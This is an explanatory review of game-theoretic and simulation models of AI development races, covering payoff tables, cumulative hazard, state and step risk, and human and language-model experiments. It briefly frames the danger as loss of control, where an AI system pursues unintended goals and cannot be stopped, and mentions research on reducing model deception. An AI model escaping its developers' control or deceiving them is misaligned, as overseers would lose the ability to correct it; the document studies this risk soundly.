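# How strategic models of AI development represent the difficulty of alignment research

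## What must a model of AI competition assume about alignment research?

Strategic models of AI development are simplified accounts, most of them mathematical, of how developers of advanced AI choose between speed and safety. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers use them to study when rival developers will race or hold back, and how much a slower pace would reduce the danger. The danger is usually loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and of checking that they do.

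Nobody knows how hard alignment research will prove to be, but a modeller has to make some assumption about it, and that assumption largely determines the results. For example, if research can't make systems safer in the model, waiting an extra year doesn't improve safety.

### Players, choices and payoffs

A strategic model in the strict sense is a game. It has players (here companies or states), choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. Because each player's payoff depends on what the others do, the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

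In a simple model, two equally skilled developers compete for a prize worth 2. Each can race (develop at full speed) or pace (develop slowly enough for safety work to keep up). If both pace, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of the prize, worth 1 on average. A developer that races against a pacing rival always wins, but its hurried system may cause a disaster that leaves both with 0. If both race, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is the same. A racing developer's average payoff therefore depends on the size of that risk.

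| Choices | Disaster risk of 15 percent | Disaster risk of 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 1 each | 1 each |
| One races, one paces | 1.7 for the racer, 0 for the other | 0.8 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 0.85 each | 0.4 each |

At 15 percent, a developer does better to race whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had both paced, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 percent, a developer does better to pace if its rival paces and to race if its rival races. There are now two equilibria, one where both race and one where both pace. Which one comes about depends on trust, and game theory does not predict it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares this to two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together, so meeting at either shop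 is stable.

The prize and the developers' motives are the same in both columns of the table. The columns differ only in how dangerous a rushed system is, which depends on what alignment research has achieved.

Other models do not include rivals' choices in the model itself. In a planner model, a single decision-maker chooses the pace for everyone, so the modeller looks for the best plan instead of an equilibrium. The model in economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is close to this form. A regulator sets rules for a developer, and the foreign rival appears only as a limit on delay, which is 12 months in the numerical scenario. A simulation is a computer program that updates quantities such as computing power and research speed step by step, under rules the modeller has chosen. In a scenario game, people play the companies and governments and make their decisions,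 while written rules or an umpire determine the consequences. All of these models still need someone to write a rule for alignment, because the planner needs to know how much waiting helps and the umpire needs some way to decide whether the new system obeys its makers.

### What "difficult" can mean

People who call alignment difficult may mean that alignment methods exist, but a system built with them arrives later, performs worse or costs more to run. This loss is called the safety tax. They may instead mean that the research is unlikely to succeed however many resources it gets, that it is slow, or that it needs a very large amount of work in total.

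Even a single scale of difficulty tends to mix these. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a well-known scale with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP (a famous question about which problems computers can solve efficiently) and impossible. A 2026 forum post, *How hard a problem is alignment*, tries to convert the marks into person-years, using estimates that mostly came from AI systems. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took more than 3 million. P versus NP needs perhaps 6,000 to 60,000, about the same as steam engines and far less than Apollo. These figures are guesses, accurate to an order of magnitude at best, and the one for P versus NP rests on an admittedly arbitrary view of how far mathematicians had got. Still, they show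 that the upper end of the scale measures the need for a new idea that money and staff cannot reliably produce.

The total amount of work also differs from the time it takes, because some work can't be split up and done in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a general version of this constraint, in which effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the means to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

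Alignment research may also be hard to do before strong systems exist. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argued that researchers had so far met only the easy kind of misbehaviour, because people could still read what the models were doing and see that it was wrong. Researchers had not yet had to oversee systems smarter than themselves. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, gave the same reason in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* for saying that the field was still working "on easy mode". But stronger systems can also do some of the research. In an August 2026 study by Anthropic, AI agents found ways to reduce failures such as deception. Their best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. However, the agents were working on failures that a test could score, which may be the easier part of alignment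 research.

Alignment work that no test can score is also difficult because its results are hard to verify. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that researchers cannot release a very capable system where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply. They can therefore fail in two different ways. They may know that they have no solution, or they may be confident that they have one when they don't. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the problem to drug testing. Testing a drug on a patient is informative but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. According to the note,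 if work on capabilities gets safe and direct feedback and work on alignment does not, automated alignment research could fail even though the problem is solvable in principle.

An example shows how these meanings differ. Suppose two research programmes each need 1,000 researcher-years, so they cost the same in wages. The testing programme consists of 1,000 separate experiments, each a year's work for one person, so 1,000 people can finish it in a year. The theory programme is a chain of ten results. Each takes 100 people a year, and they cannot start it until they have the previous one, so the chain takes ten years however many people join. A one-year pause is therefore long enough for all of the testing but only a tenth of the theory. If the experiments need a system that nobody has built yet, however, a pause today helps only the theorists. The theorists might also reach the tenth result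 with an error in the third that only a disaster would reveal, or find that the fourth problem has no solution.

### Four ways to represent safety work

Most of the models use one of four representations, meaning mathematical or rule-based forms for safety work, or a mixture of them.

In some models, developers trade speed for safety. Each developer chooses a safety level, usually a number from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and a higher level slows it down, as in the race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). This captures the temptation to cut corners very well but leaves out discovery. Complete safety is available from the start to any developer willing to slow down enough, so there is nothing for alignment research to find out, and developers don't become safer just because more time passes.

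Other models use a fixed probability of catastrophe. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, hence a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses has a safety level of 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a simpler example, with a 10 percent risk of doom and a victory worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation. If cooperation is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, breaking an agreement is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 times the chance of winning. A state therefore gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is above about 74 percent, or roughly 3 to 1 odds. The calculation is easy, and expert surveys provide estimates of the probability, but the models don't explain where the probability comes from or how a year of research would change it. This approach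 also overlaps with treating safety as a loss of speed, because precautions also slow a state down in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

A model can account for time by including a safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety methods can handle without risk of disaster. The threshold rises as the methods improve. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose speeds between 0 and 1, and the threshold rises at a constant rate between those extremes. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the danger stays the same or grows as the gap widens. Waiting can therefore reduce the danger by giving the threshold time to rise. But the model fixes this rate, so neither firm can raise it by hiring safety researchers. It also assumes that both firms can see exactly where the threshold lies, which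 real developers cannot.

In the last of the four forms, research builds a stock of safety knowledge that lowers all later risk. Gan has a developer divide its computing power among customers, stronger models and safety research, and measures knowledge by the protection it gives, so that each additional 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the danger. This is the only form in which the amount of safety work affects how fast safety improves. It requires a figure for safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that lessons from today's models apply to much stronger ones. Because knowledge accumulates smoothly, this form can't represent a problem that depends on a single missing idea, the kind of difficulty that puts P versus NP so high on Olah's scale.

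These forms capture only some meanings of "difficult". They can roughly represent research that is costly, unlikely to succeed, slow or large. Gan's equations also allow research to become more productive as systems get stronger, though the numerical scenario keeps productivity constant. None of the models represents difficulty of verification. The players know the safety level they chose, the probability they face or the threshold they are near, even though the odds may be bad. Gan's regulator does not know how productive research is, but a cap on risk in that model still depends on outside assessors who can judge the risk correctly. The models therefore cannot represent the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which a developer is confident but wrong.

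### Adding up risk over time

Once danger lasts for months or years, modellers describe it with a hazard: the chance per unit of time that disaster happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add. One percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of disaster during the year is a little lower, about 11 percent, because a disaster in March leaves nothing for April's risk to act on. In general, a cumulative hazard of H leaves a probability of e^(−H) of getting through, so the probability of disaster is

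P = 1 − e^(−H).

The cumulative hazard H and the probability P are almost equal when small, but diverge as they grow. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.6 over five years, which gives a probability of 45 percent. A probability of 75 percent leaves a one in four chance of survival, so H is ln 4, or 1.386. That figure recurs in this literature because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 75 percent in a worked example of AI development at full speed. If safety research halves the hazard throughout, H falls to 0.693 and the probability falls to 50 percent, not 37.5. Halving the hazard again lowers the probability to 29 percent.

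A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At the end of Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard reaches 1.20 a month. If it stayed at that level, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 70 percent.

### State risk and step risk

A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition, as when a car parked on a busy street is more likely to be hit the more nights it stays there. A step risk comes from making a change. Someone carrying boxes of china to a new flat may drop one, and that danger depends on how many boxes there are, whether the move takes a day or a week. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It gives asteroid strikes as a standard state risk, because a hit becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a defence.

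For AI, state risk grows with time spent at a capability level, because the longer a system is in use, the more chances it has to do harm. Step risk grows with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the new system's properties. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), step risk depends on how far the frontier moves, not on how fast.

Modellers disagree on whether AI poses step risk, state risk or both. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the first superintelligent system as a step, a single spike in danger. Delay then gives alignment researchers more time but prolongs exposure to other threats, such as asteroids. Fudenberg and Koh count only state risk, so in their model a firm that has overshot the threshold and stops remains in danger until safety catches up. Gan includes both step and state risk.

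The effect of slowing down depends on whether a risk is classified as a state risk or a step risk. Suppose a certain gain in capability takes 12 months, with a state risk of 0.01 a month and a step risk of 0.12 for the whole gain. The cumulative hazard is 0.24, which means a 21 percent chance of disaster. If the same gain takes 24 months with no safety research, the accumulated state risk doubles and the step risk stays the same, so the cumulative hazard rises to 0.36 and the chance of disaster to 30 percent. If research on the slower path halves both risks throughout, the hazard is 0.18 and the chance of disaster is 16 percent. The research has to cut both risks by a third for the slower path to be as safe as the faster one.

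## What follows if safety is a precaution that costs speed?

If a developer can make its system safe by going slower, how much it slows down depends on its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues modeled this case in 2013, and a journal published their model in 2016. In the model, the teams choose their precautions once, one team wins, and its system either works or causes a disaster. The model doesn't represent the passage of time, so the difference between state risk and step risk doesn't arise.

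### A race won by cutting corners

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how strongly the team objects to a rival winning. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the system as long as it works, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

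Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, neither of which knows how capable it or its rival is. (A team may know its staff and budget well and still have no idea how hard AI is to build.) If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. But a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 while its rival stays at 1 wins about 56 percent of the time, so it averages 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.51. The rival has the same reason to cut, and cutting stops helping only when both are at 0.75. One race in four then ends in disaster, and each team averages 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. A team that went back to complete safety alone would get about 0.35, and one that dropped to 0.5 would get about 0.33, so neither has a reason to change.

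The general rule comes from weighing a very small cut, ε. Suppose every team has safety level s and one team lowers its own by ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain is εse/μ and the loss is ε/n, and they balance when

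s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The disaster probability is 1 − s.

### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take more risk than strong ones. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1, which is x/2 in the example. The more capable team wins, and the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1.5 averages 1, so the winner's safety level averages 0.5 and the disaster risk is 50 percent.

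If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader always wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough to make overtaking unattractive. To overtake a leader with safety level s and lead Δ, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety level to s − Δ. Its payoff would be s − Δ if it overtook and s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken (or complete safety, if its lead is larger than e). The risk of disaster is therefore higher in closer races. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk in the example is about 52 percent.

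The same formulas show what happens when one feature of the example changes at a time.

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Capability matters more (μ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether publicity is worse than private knowledge depends on enmity. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is very high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Other models give different results on both points. Polborn (2025) finds in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that additional players reduce recklessness.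 Trager and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that an actor who overestimates a rival may take more risk than one who knows the truth.

### The price of safety

Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, whatever μ is. That point is two thirds of the distance between the weakest possible team and the strongest when μ = 1.5, and one third when μ = 3. Dividing every score by μ changes no team's rank and puts capability on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, complete safety lowers the score by 1/μ, so the loss is smaller when μ is high. Halving the loss, from the first row of the table to the second, removes the danger entirely when the teams know nothing and cuts it from 50 to 15 percent when each knows its own capability.

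Alignment research could reduce the speed a team loses by being careful, but no team in the model can do any. Armstrong and colleagues thought little could be done about μ, since the technology largely determines it, and suggested favouring technical approaches in which taking risks gains a team little. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Jensen and colleagues modelled subsidies for safety in 2023. Such subsidies would make it cheaper to be careful.

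Every team can be completely safe by giving up a known amount of speed, so all of the danger comes from incentives. A team without rivals would choose s = 1 and never cause a disaster. If two teams could trust each other to choose s = 1, each would still win half the time, and each team's expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of 0.375. A pause would help only if it changed what the teams want or how much they trust each other.

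The example's results depend heavily on complete safety being available. Suppose instead that the best methods allow a safety level of at most 0.6. When the teams know nothing about capabilities, both now choose 0.6, because cutting safety below that would lose them more than it gained. The disaster risk is 40 percent, higher than before, but none of it comes from rivalry. A treaty or a merger would not change the risk, and only research that raised the maximum safety level could reduce it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, which is good advice if the maximum is 1 but may achieve little if it is much lower.

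Some safety work resembles the precautions in this model. A developer that tests a finished system for another three months, or withholds it from customers until its security improves, accepts a fairly predictable delay to do something it knows how to do. The model fits this kind of work much better than it fits the search for methods that don't exist yet.

### A race in many steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes W steps of development. At each step, a developer chooses either to take precautions (SAFE) or to skip them (UNSAFE). A SAFE step costs c. An UNSAFE step avoids this cost and is s times as fast. (Both s and c have new meanings here.) At each step the developers also share a modest benefit b, which represents income from their current products, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes a large prize B.

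A developer that always plays UNSAFE has probability p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. Playing UNSAFE half the time halves that risk. The developer may also be caught at any step and earn nothing for that step.

Han's developers learn by imitation, rather than calculating their best choice as Armstrong's teams do. In the model, 100 developers meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better, though they sometimes make errors or experiment. Each follows one of three strategies: always SAFE, always UNSAFE, or a conditional strategy that starts with SAFE and then copies the rival's last move.

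In a short race, the prize is far larger than any other payoff. The payoffs below are per unit of time for a speed advantage of 1.5, where a safe developer that wins alone gets 1.

| Choices | p_r = 0.2 | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both SAFE | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| One UNSAFE, one SAFE | 1.2 and 0 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.3 and 0 |
| Both UNSAFE | 0.6 each | 0.3 each | 0.15 each |

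At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones because they reach the prize much sooner. At 0.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.8, a developer with a safe rival does best by being safe too.

Two thresholds separate these cases. Two unsafe developers get (1 − p_r)s/2 each and two safe ones get 1/2, so mutual safety is better for both when

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads by imitation depends on how each strategy does against a mixture of rivals. Against an even mixture, the safe strategy earns 1/2 from safe rivals and nothing from unsafe ones. The unsafe strategy earns (1 − p_r)s from safe rivals and half as much from unsafe ones. The safe strategy comes out ahead when

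p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, speed benefits the developers and they choose it. Above 0.78, the population settles on safety without enforcement. In between, all developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but the population drifts towards UNSAFE. Han and colleagues think a short race needs regulation only in this zone. Within it, up to a risk of 0.67, a developer gains by racing against a safe rival. From 0.67 to 0.78 it doesn't, and only the chance of meeting an unsafe rival keeps the population from settling on safety.

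The dilemma zone grows with the number of teams. With five teams, its upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one unsafe team can take the prize from four safe ones.

In a very long race the prize is too distant to matter, and income from each step decides the outcome. With b = 4, c = 1 and no risk of being caught, two safe developers earn 1 each per step and two unsafe ones earn 2 each before allowing for disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the risk of disaster, p_r, is above 0.5. But the conditional strategy beats constant UNSAFE play at any risk above 0.25, because a developer that plays UNSAFE against it soon faces an unsafe rival. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the developers are therefore more careful than their joint income justifies, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range.

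That conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the average payoff of the developers, which leaves out customers, bystanders and later generations. A firm that wants to move 50 percent faster may reasonably accept a one in three chance of losing its own earnings, but accepting that risk would be absurd if the disaster killed people who had no stake in the prize.

### Who suffers the disaster

A disaster in this model ruins only the developer that cut corners, while its careful rival carries on as before. This is a reasonable picture of a product recall or a ruinous lawsuit, but not of loss of control. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

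In a supplement, Han and colleagues let the disaster also destroy part or all of a safe rival's payoff. In short races this changes neither threshold, because the safe developer has already lost the prize to its faster rival and has almost nothing left to lose. In long races, sharing the risk makes UNSAFE play more common, because a developer has less reason to be careful when care no longer protects it from its rival's accident. With fully shared risk, the threshold at which the conditional strategy takes hold rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the same level at which mutual safety becomes worthwhile, so the excess of caution disappears. Han and colleagues conclude that holding unsafe developers responsible for bad outcomes helps to limit unsafe behaviour in long races.

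Even the shared version includes only the competitors' payoffs. It also assigns the same probability of disaster whether one developer is unsafe or two are, although an accident would presumably be more likely with two hurried systems.

A SAFE step avoids risk but produces no knowledge that would make later steps safer, so an UNSAFE step near the end of the race is as dangerous as one at the start. The thresholds still show how alignment research would matter if someone added it to the model. Research that lowered p_r from 0.6 to 0.2 would turn a dilemma into a race in which speed is worth the risk. Research that cut it only from 0.9 to 0.6 would make each unsafe step safer but move developers out of the zone where they choose safety without outside enforcement. In the short race with s = 1.5, a population of always-safe developers runs no risk, while the always-unsafe population that would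 replace it runs a 60 percent risk.

### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the step-by-step game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the study. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. A Safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. The Unsafe move also had a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player did. Each game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

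The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But the winner, unlike the losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent played Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent. A person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict Unsafe play either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. From the second round on, that group played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent in each of the other two groups.

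People have a good reason to play Unsafe now and then, even when constant Unsafe play would be ruinous, because a player gains by being only slightly less careful than the other. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would get 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would average about 7. But against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize at a 10 percent risk of a setback, which is worth about 99 points on average. The same incentive leads Armstrong's teams to choose less than complete safety.

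The effects that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after their rival had done so. This finding has the best support, but the estimate was less than half as large and just missed the usual standard of significance in a separate analysis that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others overall. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. Being behind was associated with more Unsafe play after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but the effect was significant only when the analysis included each player's opening move. In simpler analyses without interactions between the factors, being behind was associated with less Unsafe play.

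In a parallel study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Both researchers who ran the human experiment took part, so the study is not an independent check. It collected 60 sequences of play from each of seven models. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe play was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models, compared with 56 percent for people. Individual people varied much more than runs of the same model. Claude Opus 5 also responded to risk far more sharply than people did, playing Unsafe almost constantly at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest.

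Pham and colleagues did not measure how well the seven models in their main comparison understood the game. They put 685 test questions to another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The models' behaviour was also easy to steer. Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when a line in the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. In races with three to five players, the two models tested showed no steady rise in Unsafe play as the group grew, but the payoffs and the prompt also changed with the number of players.

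These results are weak evidence of how much risk a real AI company would take. The human players were individuals with a few pounds at stake, and nobody else suffered from their setbacks. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without competition. It does give some support to the conditional strategy's assumption that people respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own. Neither study could test whether safety is a precaution that sacrifices a known amount of speed, because the researchers built that into the rules. Every player was told what an Unsafe move gained and how much danger it added, whereas the managers of an AI company would have to guess both.

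### A budget in place of a price

More recent work treats safety as something that uses scarce resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first. Investing in safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, but delays its arrival.

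Splitting the industry into more firms makes the outcome worse even if their combined resources stay the same. Each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. This agrees with most of Armstrong's results on the number of teams, although teams in Armstrong's model have no budgets, so adding more of them doesn't leave each with fewer resources.

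There is also a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains, in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a firm values winning safely at 10, a catastrophe at −10 and a rival's safe success at 0, and that whoever builds AGI runs a 60 percent risk of catastrophe. Winning is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 on average, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, staying out is worth −6. Firms in this position may sincerely ask for rules that bind the whole industry while continuing to invest as fast as they can.

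A firm can sometimes improve matters alone by making a believable commitment to go slowly and spend more on safety. Its competitors respond by slowing down too, and all of them may gain. In Armstrong's two-team example, this happens when neither team knows its own or the other's capability. If one team publicly binds itself to complete safety, the other's best response is to raise its safety level from 0.75 to about 0.9. The committed team still wins 44 percent of the time, since it may turn out to be the more capable one, and its average payoff rises from 0.375 to about 0.44. The risk of disaster falls from 25 to about 6 percent. Such a commitment helps only if rivals believe it and a careful team still has a fair chance of winning. In the introductory game of racing and pacing, where a racer always beats a pacer, a firm that committed to pacing would lose to a rival that raced.

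The most distinctive result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is that giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can make the finished system safer, because firms have room to invest in safety as well as speed, but above it they make the system more dangerous. The researchers therefore see a case for combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain, and for a cautious public project that would encourage private firms to be more careful too. The case for more support assumes that extra resources can improve safety. If alignment requires an idea that nobody has had, a richer firm gets its system sooner and may have little more to spend its safety budget on than a poor one.

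## What follows if misalignment is a fixed probability?

If no amount of money, care or time can change the odds that a powerful AI system escapes its makers' control, the only decision left is whether to build it. Some models take almost exactly this form: the system has a fixed chance of causing disaster, and the question is who would still want to build it.

A 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, has about the plainest version. Two rivals each build or pause. If both pause, nothing happens and each gets 0. The winner of a safe race gets W, and a disaster costs everyone D. With a probability p of disaster, building against a rival that pauses is worth (1 − p)W − pD on average, so pausing is better when

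p > W/(W + D).

The cutoff is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if it is equally bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the cutoff, because nobody loses to a rival that has paused. Below the cutoff, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, also called an assurance game or a trust dilemma. Mutual pausing and mutual building are then both equilibria, as in the introductory game at a 60 percent risk.

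### Two countries and a shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and accelerating shifts resources away from reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which can stand for the probability of a disaster times the damage it would do.

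Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore gives a country a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2.

| Choices | Cost of 1: prisoner's dilemma | Cost of 3: trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for the faster, 3 for the other | 5 for the faster, 1 for the other |
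| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

In a second version, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. A steady pace can then be stable even in the left-hand column, provided it earns more than acceleration does before AGI arrives. It has to earn at least 1 more per round if the chance of arrival is 50 percent, and at least 0.11 more if the chance is 10 percent. In this version, c is still the same in every round. A RAND follow-up, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate, which could also create conditions for cooperation.

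### Is the rival already racing?

If a country's rival accelerates, the country gains 2 by accelerating too, in both columns of the table. It would still gain 2 if c were 100, because it incurs c either way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model on this point, in which each player decides when to deploy AGI during a race that has already begun. The size of a shared catastrophe cancels out, so players deploy even when they expect the result to be worse than nothing, as do the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. A bigger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they deploy. Tan argues that RAND's result differs because Abraham and colleagues study countries that have yet to choose, so both could still hold back.

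Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that informed states would prefer mutual restraint, without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. They start from a premise that supporters of racing already accept, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental work) would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage would require a very rapid jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with a slow one. But a rapid jump would leave little time to develop methods of control and would give rivals a reason to attack before the project is finished. A state that won would also risk handing overwhelming power at home to the few people who control the system.

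Whether a state holds back still depends on what it expects of its rival. In one of the paper's examples, the US is 90 percent confident of controlling a superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. The US therefore builds, because the 10 percent risk of losing control is lower than the 20 percent risk from holding back. Inspections that cut the chance of China building to 5 percent would reverse the decision. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table swaps the last two, which contradicts the text.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above one in nine, so inspections could be far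 from perfect and still be enough.

The disagreement with Tan is therefore partly about facts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the US is closer to the situation Katzke and Futerman describe.

### A moratorium on superintelligence

Roussel and colleagues have two states choose between racing and a temporary halt. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A catastrophe costs both states C. If s is a state's own safety level and r its rival's, its expected payoff is

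(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

As before, pausing means a safety level of 1 and racing means a level of s = 0.85. Racing against a pausing rival also multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and σ measures how unpredictable the contest is. At σ = 0.1, one of the settings in the paper, this raises the racer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 82%. The payoffs below are for equally capable states with W = 1.

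| Choices | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 each | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| One races, one pauses | 0.57 and 0.06 | 0.20 and −0.31 | −0.53 and −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 each | −0.18 each | −1.08 each |

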